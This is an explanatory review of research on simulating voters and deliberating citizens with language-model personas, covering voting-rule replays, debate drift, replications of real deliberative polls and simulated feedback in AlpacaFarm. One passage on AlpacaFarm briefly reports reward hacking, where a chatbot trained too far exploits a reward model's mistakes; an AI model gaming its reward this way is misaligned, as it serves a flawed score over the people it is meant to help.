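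Z had no such margin. It cost 40% of the budget and had the support of 40% of the voters, so losing one supporter made it unaffordable at the start, and after it lost two, even the completion step could not fund it. If Z had cost 20, its two remaining supporters could still have bought it under equal shares, despite the same error. The rule therefore protects a minority project reliably from simulation error only when the project's real support is well above the minimum needed to buy it.

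Another test by Majumdar and colleagues shows that, at least in Aarau, the stability of equal shares does not depend on personas or on the pairwise measure. They removed human voters at random and counted how many projects entered or left the winning set. When half of the voters were removed, an average of 1.9 projects changed under equal shares and 3.6 under greedy selection, even though equal shares had more winners that could change.

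Evidence from many towns suggests the opposite. Boehmer and colleagues randomly added and removed approvals in 460 real participatory budgeting votes, keeping the expected number of approvals on each ballot the same. For each vote and rule, they looked for the lowest noise level, up to 25%, at which the set of winners changed more than half the time.

| Rule | Votes whose result usually changed at a noise level of 25% or less | At 5% or less |
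|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 77 | 17 |
| Phragmén's rule | 151 | 47 |
| Equal shares | 187 | 75 |

Of the rules Boehmer and colleagues tested, greedy selection was the most robust and equal shares the least, as they had expected. Greedy selection depends only on the order of the vote totals, so most changes to individual ballots have no effect. Under equal shares, one additional approval changes which voters pay for a project, and therefore what they can afford next.

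The two studies measure different things, which partly explains why their results disagree. Boehmer and colleagues count a result as changed if even one project differs, which is a strict test for a rule that funds many projects. Under every rule, more than 95% of the originally funded projects kept their funding on average, even at the highest noise level. So a rule's result can be more likely to change even though most of its winners stay the same. The votes also differ, because Aarau had announced that it would use equal shares before residents proposed their projects, which may have encouraged cheaper proposals than in towns that use greedy selection.

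Personas from one model tend to share errors, and a shared error can remove a whole minority from the simulated ballots. Neither test with random changes reproduces this kind of error. Removing voters at random leaves each group's share about the same on average, and Boehmer and colleagues' noise affects each voter independently. Majumdar and colleagues' main comparison did include real persona errors, and the proportional rules did better than greedy selection, but it covered only one town's projects. The researchers wanted to use more votes from a public archive, but the archive lacks the information about voters' preferences needed to create personas.

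The measure accounts for some of the advantage and Aarau's many cheap projects probably account for much of the rest, so the case that the advantage is a general property of fair rules is weak. Majumdar and colleagues also did not test whether the simulation accurately reproduces the difference between the rules, such as how many more voters get a project they supported under one rule than under another.

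### Predicting totals from a few voters

Personas may be more useful for extending a small sample of real votes than for replacing it. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 participants saw two policies at a time, from a set of 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and chose the one they preferred. They made 8,719 choices in total, about 33 each.

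The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) six models on the profiles and choices of half of the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their profiles. Llama 2 was right 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without fine-tuning, the models chose whichever policy was presented first.

The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing participants always prefer Bolsonaro's. When a left-wing participant had chosen one of Lula's policies over one that was not his, the bundle rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction, so they had learned more than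 party loyalty. All six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education.

To combine the choices, Gudiño and colleagues gave each policy a win rate, a score inspired by the Borda count. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times participants chose policy i over policy j, the win rate of policy i is

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ).

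They then tested how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates of all 267 participants. Win rates from a random 5%, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. When a model trained on those 13 people also predicted the choices of about 50 others, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the model's predictions added only seven to ten percentage points.

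Noise helps explain the large gain at 5%. Thirteen people made about 430 choices, so each policy appeared only about 13 times, and its win rate could easily be wrong by chance. A model that can judge from the text which policies are broadly popular fills in much of the missing information. The researchers compared the result only with the raw sample, so the gain does not show that a language model was needed. A conventional statistical model might also have reduced the noise.

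Some errors also don't lower their score. It is a squared correlation, so it would stay at 100% even if the simulation moved every win rate halfway towards 50%. The policies would still be in the right order, which is enough for choosing the top ten. But a procedure that adopted only policies with a win rate above 60% might adopt far too few.

Simulating individual voters may be unnecessary if the designer needs only the vote totals. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 estimate each project's votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw without personas. The models received the projects and results of the city's previous vote. In the best set-up for each city and year, the τ between the predicted and real rankings was 0.39 to 0.56, similar to that of the GPT-4 personas in Zurich. The best conventional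 machine-learning method did somewhat worse in all six votes, with a τ of 0.30 to 0.44.

Even a fairly good ranking can place a winner low. In Toulouse, where greedy selection funded 72 of 183 projects, the most accurate model reached a τ of 0.46 when it was also given the project descriptions. It still ranked one winner 149th, so a shortlist based on its predictions would have needed at least 149 projects to include every winner.

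Equal shares also can't be applied from vote totals alone, as Zambrano and colleagues point out, because the result depends on which voters supported which projects. In the ten-voter case, X and Y have six votes each and Z has four. If one of Z's votes came from a supporter of X and Y, and the tenth voter supported nothing, the totals would be the same. But that supporter would have spent all their money on X, leaving Z's other three supporters with only 30 between them, too little to fund Z unless a completion step added it.

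## Simulated deliberation compared with controls and real groups

Persona agents often change position when they talk to one another, and their transcripts usually read like a considerate debate. To test whether the agents really influence one another, researchers have removed parts of the simulated discussion and had agents repeat discussions that real groups held.

### Drift towards the model's own opinion

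*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) staged debates between simulated Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, using GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all long outdated. Some debates included a third agent that was told only "You are an American", to measure the model's own leaning. After each round, every agent privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

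The third agent's ratings hardly moved, and the partisans' ratings drifted towards them. On three of the four topics the third agent leaned towards the Democratic view, so the Republican's ratings moved the most. On illegal immigration it leaned neither way, and the partisans moved towards the middle. The partisans' ratings also drifted when the researchers left out the third agent, and even when two Republicans debated each other. People, by contrast, tend to become more polarized when they talk with their own side, as Labour and Conservative supporters in England did when Hobolt and colleagues had them discuss government policy.

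To test whether the model's leaning caused the drift, the researchers changed it. They asked a simulated Republican 100 questions, collected 20 answers to each and trained one of the open models on the results. The personas stayed the same, but their ratings moved towards the Republican view. Training on a simulated Democrat's answers moved them the other way. This is good evidence that the underlying model influences its personas' ratings, but it doesn't show whether the agents would drift without one another. Testing that requires a debate in which each agent hears only itself, which Jang and colleagues ran two years later.

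### The Korean personas before any discussion

Jang and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, first checked whether their agents' initial opinions matched the public's. They took eight questions from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. Each of the 640 personas chose between two positions, such as prioritizing environmental protection or economic growth. The main model was GPT-6-sol.

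Across questions and demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points. For example, almost every persona preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the public. Two personas from the same demographic cell also gave identical answers far more often than two real respondents did.

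The personas also failed to show which groups favoured a position more. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference ten times. Many of the real differences were small and may have been due to chance, but of the 39 that exceeded five points, the personas matched only 14 and reversed 19. For example, when asked whether to fight pollution with stronger penalties or voluntary efforts, personas aged 60 and over favoured penalties least, at 32%, while real people of that age favoured them slightly more than those in their twenties did.

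Without any persona, the model's answers were 41 points from the public's on average. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, but adding a full life story did not reduce it further, leaving it at 31. The other five models had gaps of 23 to 31 points, and none matched the direction of more than half of the group differences.

The question format might have caused the gap, because the real respondents had ranked their choices from longer lists. The researchers therefore also gave the personas the original questionnaire, but the gap was slightly larger. On housing policy, 99% of personas put a dedicated supply of housing among their top two choices, compared with 34% of real respondents.

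### Why the agents changed sides

Jang and colleagues ran their three-round debates in evenly split groups of six, then repeated the debates with parts removed or added. The last column gives the range across the six models.

| Version | What each agent sees before it votes again | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Everyone's contributions | 41–50% |
| Sealed monologue | Only its own contributions | 39–44% |
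| Re-ask | Only the question | 5–30% |
| Debate with position restated | Everyone's contributions, after a first-round prompt that named its side | 0–15% |

The re-ask measures how much answers change when nothing happens between two votes. The monologue adds the effect of writing out one's own arguments, and the debate adds the effect of hearing other agents' arguments. Most of the change had already appeared by the monologue stage, so it did not require other agents.

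The final split between positions was also nearly the same with and without peers. The next table gives the percentage of GPT-6-sol agents holding the first position after three rounds. Every room started at 50%. The table omits the parental leave question because too few personas held the minority view to fill a balanced room.

| First position | Public | Personas before debate | After debate | After monologue |
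|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
| Flood and heat protection before clean energy | 70 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| More childcare before better teaching | 58 | 79 | 93 | 97 |
| Tax breaks before cash for families | 56 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Easier housing loans before reserved housing | 53 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

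In each case the room moved from an even split towards the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. On six of the seven questions, even rooms that began unanimously on opposite sides ended close together. Taubenfeld and colleagues had seen this drift, and it happens even without a debate.

Peers did have a small influence, but it does not show in the averages. For GPT-6-sol, the debate and monologue versions of a room differed by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue did. Discussion must therefore have moved some rooms up and others down. The effect was largest on penalties for pollution, the only question that had divided the personas before the debate. Designers studying persuasion should probably choose topics on which the model has no strong leaning.

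Restating each agent's position had a far larger effect. In the ordinary debate, an agent never sees its first answer again, so it has no record of the opinion it is supposed to reconsider, whereas a person arrives at a meeting knowing what they think. When the researchers added one line to the first-round prompt telling each agent which side it supported, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero.

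Seeing their own earlier speeches seems to keep agents from changing sides. In a further test, GPT-6-sol agents argued an assigned side in an opening speech, and none of them left that side. When the researchers hid each agent's own speeches from it before the vote, 47% ended on the other side. Hiding the speeches of one peer from the same side made no difference. Jang and colleagues leave open whether the agents persuade themselves, try to be consistent or read their own speeches as instructions.

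One sentence in a prompt can therefore determine whether simulated citizens appear to change their minds. A council might use such a simulation to decide whether a citizens' panel needs one round of discussion or three. Both formats would seem to change nobody's mind if the prompt included the sentence, but both might seem persuasive if it didn't.

Someone reading the transcripts would not notice the problem. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored them for qualities that researchers look for in human deliberation. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored higher than ordinary rooms on respect (1.95 out of 2, against 1.25) and on responding to earlier points. The monologues scored at least as well as the debates on the quality of their reasons. When two of the authors marked a sample by hand, they agreed on the quality of the reasons only slightly more than they would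 have by chance, so the scores are rough.

### A real panel on two nuclear reactors

Jang and colleagues also tested their agents against the 2017 Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. The 498 agents were based on records from the first survey and matched the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent received its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and debated in 83 groups of six.

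The table gives support for resuming construction, as a percentage of those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
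| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The panel kept its majority for resuming construction, but all six models ended with a majority for halting it. Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming in five models, by up to 28 points, while the panel's support rose slightly after it received its own materials. In four models, the agents that talked to one another ended further from the panel than those that talked to themselves.

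The agents predicted differences between groups better than the personas in the national surveys had. Where two real groups differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The improvement may have come from including party in these profiles, which the earlier ones left out. The estimated support within each group was still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

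The panel's steady percentages leave out undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The main visible change was that undecided people chose a side, which a simulation offering only two answers cannot show. When the researchers added an undecided option, 11% of GPT-6-sol's agents and 67% of GPT-6-luna's started out undecided.

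Telling each agent its respondent's real first answer improved the match with real groups, bringing the final result to between 51% and 54% in five models. This was mostly because the agents repeated the human answer in their prompts. When that answer conflicted with the view an agent had formed from the summaries, the agent ended on the side in the prompt at least 88% of the time.

A separate test examined whether agents respond differently to an argument depending on who is said to have made it. Each agent read an argument against its current position, and the researchers changed only the label naming the source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the label said they had just made the argument themselves, 75% when there was no label, 34% when the label named an expert, and 18% when it named another participant. Agents in all six models switched most often when the argument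 was labelled as their own, and less often when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. This would help explain why removing the peers changed so little. The real panel did not take this test, so it is unclear how far people discount one another's arguments.

All the models correctly reported the real panel's decision when asked directly. To check whether this knowledge affected the debates, Jang and colleagues gave the plant a fictional name and removed the date and local place names. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved much further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%. Memory of the case therefore doesn't explain the failure, and may even have made some models look better than they were.

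The researchers acknowledge most of the comparison's limits. Three short rounds are a poor substitute for three days with expert presentations, questions and moderators. The organizers released no individual records from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the simulated people who changed their minds correspond to the real people who did. Each profile held only five facts, and the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A more detailed simulation might match the real groups more closely, but the simpler ones in use today share many of these limits.

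### Reactions to a balanced briefing

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used a different design and found similar problems. It drew on America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters. Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each participant, gave it the balanced policy briefing and compared its answers before and after. Five of the questions were about supporters of the opposing party, for example whether they were thinking clearly.

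On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points. Hostility rose by 0.50 points among GPT-5.1's personas, hardly changed among DeepSeek V3's, and fell by five to seven times the human amount among those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The real participants had also met one another and questioned experts, so the sizes of these changes are not strictly comparable. Even so, a designer would conclude that balanced information increases hostility, reduces it or has no effect, depending on which model they used.

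Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, because the reversal disappeared without it. The unrelated articles also reduced hostility more than three times as much as a real deliberative event does, so a change in hostility after a briefing is weak evidence that the agents weighed its arguments.

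As in the Korean rooms, the personas could not see their first answers when they voted again. Wali and Tayyab defend this by noting that the human participants did not see their earlier answers either. However, people can still remember their opinions, while the personas had no memory of their first answers.

They advise running a small deliberative poll with people on the same subject before trusting a simulation. A designer would reject any model that reverses the human change on questions about group identity, and scale down the results of any model that exaggerates it. Scaling works only if a model exaggerates to the same degree under every procedure. But adding other agents' responses raised Gemini's exaggeration from about 6.5 times the human change to 18 times, so a correction estimated from one format can fail in another.

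### Groups that agree too often

When a task has a correct answer, researchers can measure accuracy separately from agreement. In the Wason task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". They should turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, since only those cards could break the rule. In Shao (2026), *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, 11% of participants were right before discussion and 33% afterwards.

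Shao took 100 groups from a public collection of online discussions and created one agent for each participant. Shao gave each agent its participant's answer from before the discussion and told it to reason from that answer and defend it. Without this step, the model would have solved the puzzle far more often than people do. The agents could speak or pass in each round. They ran on one DeepSeek model in two modes, ordinary chat and step-by-step reasoning.

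The first difficulty was counting how often the real groups agreed.

| Whose final answers count | Real groups in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded answer | 24.0% |
| Only answers that members submitted | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted a message | 57.0% |
| Every member's, in the 45 groups where everyone posted | 51.1% |

The first figure is low because about a fifth of participants never wrote anything. If three members of a group agree on an answer but the fourth has left the computer, the fourth member's original choice stays on record and the group counts as divided. The agents almost never stayed silent, and the software required each of them to give a final answer.

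Under the first definition, the agents' rate of full agreement exceeded the human rate by 62 percentage points in chat mode and 72 in reasoning mode. In the 45 groups where everyone had posted, the gap was 34 and 44 points. A comparison based on submitted answers gave nearly the same result. Shao preregistered the first comparison and adopted the other two after seeing the data, but those two support the hypothesis that agents agree too much less strongly than the first does. The 45 groups were smaller than average, so the gap in larger groups may differ.

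The shortage of quiet members also limits which procedures a simulation can test. A facilitator who draws out quiet members may improve a real meeting, but would have almost nobody to draw out in a simulation where 0.2% of members are quiet.

Hiding the other agents' messages reduced agreement much more in chat mode than in reasoning mode. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement came from interaction, unlike in the Korean debates. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, because the agents mostly abandoned their assigned answers and solved the puzzle separately. Interaction also spread mistakes in chat mode, where 32% of groups agreed on a wrong answer when agents could read one another's messages, compared with 5% when they worked alone.

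Agreement did not indicate accuracy once the puzzle became unfamiliar. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same. The groups in reasoning mode still agreed 99% of the time, but three quarters of them agreed on a wrong answer. Only 13% of the human groups in the original discussions had agreed on a wrong answer.

A small second study suggests that simulations can make the opposite error, too little convergence, when a question has no correct answer. Twenty Japanese students in five groups discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those with and without job-hunting experience began with very different views, which largely converged. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the agents closed only about a third as much of the gap as the students did, although repeated reminders of their initial views brought them closer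 to the human result. Five groups and one run per version are too few to establish a pattern.

### Measuring whether a group has deliberated

Many theorists of deliberation also consider agreement a poor measure of success, since they want participants to understand one another's reasons even if they still disagree. *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduced DelibSim, a simulation environment meant to measure this understanding. Five agents discuss a topic from a real citizens' assembly and complete the assembly's survey before and after. The benchmark covers 12 topics and 11 combinations of models and settings, in 1,980 runs. A third of the runs skip the discussion to show how much the answers vary without it.

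Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, explains the main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of statements about the topic and rank several policies. For each pair of participants i and j, let cᵢⱼ be the correlation between their ratings and pᵢⱼ the correlation between their rankings. With N pairs,

DRI = 1 − (2/N) × Σ |cᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ|.

The index is high when pairs of people agree on policies about as much as they agree on reasons. Suppose a bus driver and a doctor disagree about both what the town needs and which project to fund, with a correlation of −0.6 on each. The difference between their two correlations is zero, which is ideal. A pharmacist and the driver have a correlation of 0.8 on reasons but only 0.2 on projects, a difference of 0.6. If the difference for the pharmacist and the doctor is 0.3, the average across the three pairs is 0.3 and the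 index is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Five identical agents would score a perfect 1, because both correlations would be 1 for every pair. DelibSim therefore also measures how far apart the participants' answers are.

| | Simulated groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Distance between members before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
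| Change in that distance | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The simulated figures for the index and the distances come from runs with agents prompted to be respectful, give reasons and avoid premature agreement. Their discussions were about as good as human ones by the usual standards of politeness and reasoning. The index rose less than a third as much as it did in human groups, and the rise was not statistically reliable after correction for testing several topics. The index rose most for a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell for Swiss health care and for begging in Uppsala.

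The low starting distance is not very surprising, since the agents in the main study had no personas and most groups were therefore five copies of one model. Mixing models from different companies raised the distance only to about 9.5. To see whether personas would help, Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five clusters by opinion and wrote a persona for each cluster. The distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve over 60 discussions. The agents came to agree more about the reasons but not about the policies, whereas in the human assemblies agreement on policies rose the most.

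Flechtner concludes that adding diversity does not restore the human pattern, but the pilot's design weakens this conclusion. Every cluster received one seat, although clusters in one assembly ranged from one person to 14, so rare views had far more weight than in the real assembly. The prompt also told agents to adopt their viewpoint "consistently" in the discussion and the surveys. In the Korean rooms, a single line naming an agent's side had almost stopped opinion change, and the instruction to be consistent may have had the same effect here.

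### Surfacing arguments for people to inspect

A simulation may produce useful arguments even if it cannot predict how a panel will vote. Before a citizens' panel meets, its organizers could run many simulated debates, list the reasons that come up and use the list to prepare briefing material or find experts. How often each reason came up would not matter, because people would judge each argument on its merits. Jang and colleagues consider this use more promising than predicting votes. Their GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in the first round and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides.

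Flechtner makes a similar distinction. A language model can be a tool for summarizing information or pointing out considerations that participants have missed, as long as people decide what counts as a good reason. Treating the model as a member of the group, with a view that deserves weight, requires evidence that it can reason across perspectives.

There is little direct evidence for the weaker use either. The surveys behind the Korean study recorded opinions but not arguments, so the researchers could not check whether their agents had found the reasons that real people give. Counting reasons per agent also doesn't show how many different reasons the group produced, since six agents may repeat the same four. Flechtner reports that agents in DelibSim rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated parts of a shared one. Such discussions may leave out the objections that organizers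 most need to hear.

A validation study could start with a topic that a real panel discussed after the model's training ended. Researchers would list the distinct reasons in the panel's transcripts and count how many the simulation also found for each group. Suppose residents discussing a proposed bus route gave 40 reasons and the simulation found 30 of them. The simulation's list would be useful unless all ten missing reasons came from people living beside the route. Researchers would also need to ask members of each group whether they recognize the arguments attributed to them, because personas sometimes express an outsider's idea of a group. Finally, they should compare the simulation with a single request for arguments on both sides, without personas or debate. If that request produces an equally complete list, simulating the public adds expense without finding more reasons.

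*DeliberationBench* (2026) tested how conversations with six language models about 65 policy proposals affected the opinions of 4,088 Americans. On average, their opinions shifted in much the same direction as those of participants in earlier deliberative polls, but the spread of opinion widened, whereas it had narrowed in the polls. Conversation with a model may influence people more than a printed list of arguments would, so organizers who show machine-written arguments to a panel should measure its members' opinions before and after, and compare the results with those from a panel that prepared without the arguments.

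## Procedures tested first in simulation and then with people

A few research groups have designed or ranked methods using simulated people and then tried them with real people. These studies provide the most direct evidence on whether simulation results hold for real people, because they test the conclusion drawn from a simulation as well as the simulated answers behind it. The clearest successes come from tasks narrower than politics, such as judging a chatbot's replies or dividing money in a game.

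### Ranking training methods in AlpacaFarm

Developers often improve a chatbot by showing people two replies to the same request, asking which is better and training the model on their choices. Several training methods can use these choices, but comparing the methods with human feedback is expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the people with simulated annotators and checked whether the methods ranked in the same order as with human feedback.

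The 13 simulated annotators used several OpenAI models and prompts with different formats and examples. They did not differ in age, politics or values. They agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). When the annotators produced training data, the software reversed a quarter of their choices at random.

The added errors made the simulation more realistic. Many of the methods first train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If this training goes too far, the chatbot exploits the reward model's mistakes and people like its replies less. This happened with human feedback and with the noisy annotators, but not with a single GPT-4 prompt, whose choices were much more consistent than people's. With that prompt, picking the highest-scoring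 of 1,024 replies looked much better than PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, but PPO did better with human feedback. The single prompt ranked the methods wrongly even though its choices matched people's as often as those of the pool of 13 did.

Random reversals do not change which reply the annotators favour on average. If they prefer reply A with probability p, the probability after the reversals is

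0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p,

which is above one half exactly when p is. An 80% preference becomes a 65% preference.

The table shows how often judges preferred each system's replies to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. All six systems started from the same small open model. Two were fine-tuned on example answers and used no feedback, so only their judges differed.

| System | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
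|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 replies | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on the best of many replies) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (training on the preferred reply in each pair) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Only the two fine-tuned systems changed places. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is

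1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94.

The paper's figure of 0.98 also covers models that the researchers did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original open model. These differed so much in quality that almost any judge would have ranked them correctly. The four methods that learned from feedback ranked in the same order in simulation and with people, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. Some of the agreement may reflect a shared preference for length, because both simulated and human annotators favoured longer replies and training with feedback made replies longer.

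Simulated feedback cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons, a fiftieth of the price of human feedback. Dubois and colleagues did not test two other methods with people because both had done badly in development. If either method would have worked well with people, the study could not have shown it. Špecián's plan to simulate many designs and discard the weak ones carries the same risk.

The ranking of methods carried over from simulation to people, but the chatbots trained in simulation did not do well with human judges. The judges preferred the PPO model trained on noisy simulated feedback to Davinci003 only 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before that training and 55% for PPO trained on human feedback. Similarly, a town might use simulated ballots to choose a voting rule, but it should then apply the rule to its residents' ballots.

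### From helpfulness to contested values

People who judge helpfulness are mostly trying to estimate the same thing, so researchers can treat much of their disagreement as error. Dubois and colleagues recruited 34 human annotators and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time, but election organizers can't exclude voters for disagreeing with them.

Random error also can't reproduce a minority, as the ballot replays showed. Suppose 30 of 100 residents always prefer health projects to parks. Simulated residents who all prefer parks but answer wrongly 30% of the time produce the right totals on average, but there is no minority for a proportional rule to represent. AlpacaFarm's success therefore supports checking simulators by how they rank procedures, but its high correlation is little evidence of how well simulated voters would rank voting rules.

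More recent evidence is less encouraging, even for a nonpolitical task. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested algorithms that infer how a user likes texts to be written, first on users simulated by GPT-4o and then on people. The two sets of results differed widely. The paper lists several human factors that a simulation can miss, including people's tendency to settle for something good enough, and suggests that its own experimental design may have widened the gap.

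The design of *PRISM-X* (2026) can help locate such errors. It pairs a human trial of personalized chatbots with users that GPT-4o simulates from the same participants' profiles. In one condition, the simulated user ranks four models after reading the person's conversations with them. In the other, it ranks them after holding its own conversations. If its rankings are accurate only in the first condition, the problem lies in how it converses. Researchers could test simulated deliberation the same way, by having some agents vote after reading a real panel's transcript and others after their own discussion.

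### A redistribution rule designed on virtual players

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used simulated people to design a rule and then let real people vote on it. Groups of four played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was ten or fewer. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

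Suppose the richer player receives ten coins and contributes five, while the others receive two each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal for everyone | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
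| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. These virtual players were not language models and were trained only on data from the game. A learning algorithm then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from the virtual players. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival, then voted on which to use in a final round played for more money. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

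The final rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It won a majority of the human votes against every rival rule.

| Rival | Human votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule designed on "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

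The simulation also predicted that the liberal egalitarian rule would be the hardest standard rule to beat. That rule was strongest in a tournament among virtual players, and with real players it came closest to beating the AI-designed rule. Although the AI-designed rule led overall, it won only 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule when starting wealth was most unequal.

The comparison with "rational" players is the most useful for anyone building simulated electorates, because the researchers changed only the simulated people. They replaced the imitations with players trained to maximize their own winnings and designed a new rule the same way. That rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who were a majority of each group, but the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. The more realistic players led to a more popular rule only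 when wealth was unequal. When all players started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular.

Researchers could test language-model personas in the same way. They could design one rule using personas built from interview data and another using personas given only an age and party, then let residents choose between the two rules. But a good result for the virtual players doesn't imply a good result for personas. Koster and colleagues trained the players on people's choices in the same game and corrected them with further human data, while most personas are built without data on how people respond to the procedure being tested.

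### The election inside the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground, uses simulated voters as a working part. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
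2. A language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the personalized reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each statement. The software turns these predictions into one ranking per member.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The members see several statements and rank them themselves. The Schulze method then selects a winner from these real rankings.
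6. The members write critiques of the winner, and the machine uses them to produce revised statements, which the members rank again.

The Schulze method compares each pair of candidates. A candidate that beats every other one head to head wins, but sometimes the majority's preferences form a cycle. For example, if nine residents rank three statements, a majority could prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

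| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. To break the cycle, the method also counts indirect wins, each of which is as strong as the weakest direct win in its chain. A beats C indirectly through B with a strength of 6, the smaller of 6 and 7, which is more than the 5 of C's direct win over A. B beats A indirectly through C with a strength of only 5, which is less than the 6 of A's direct win over B, so A wins.

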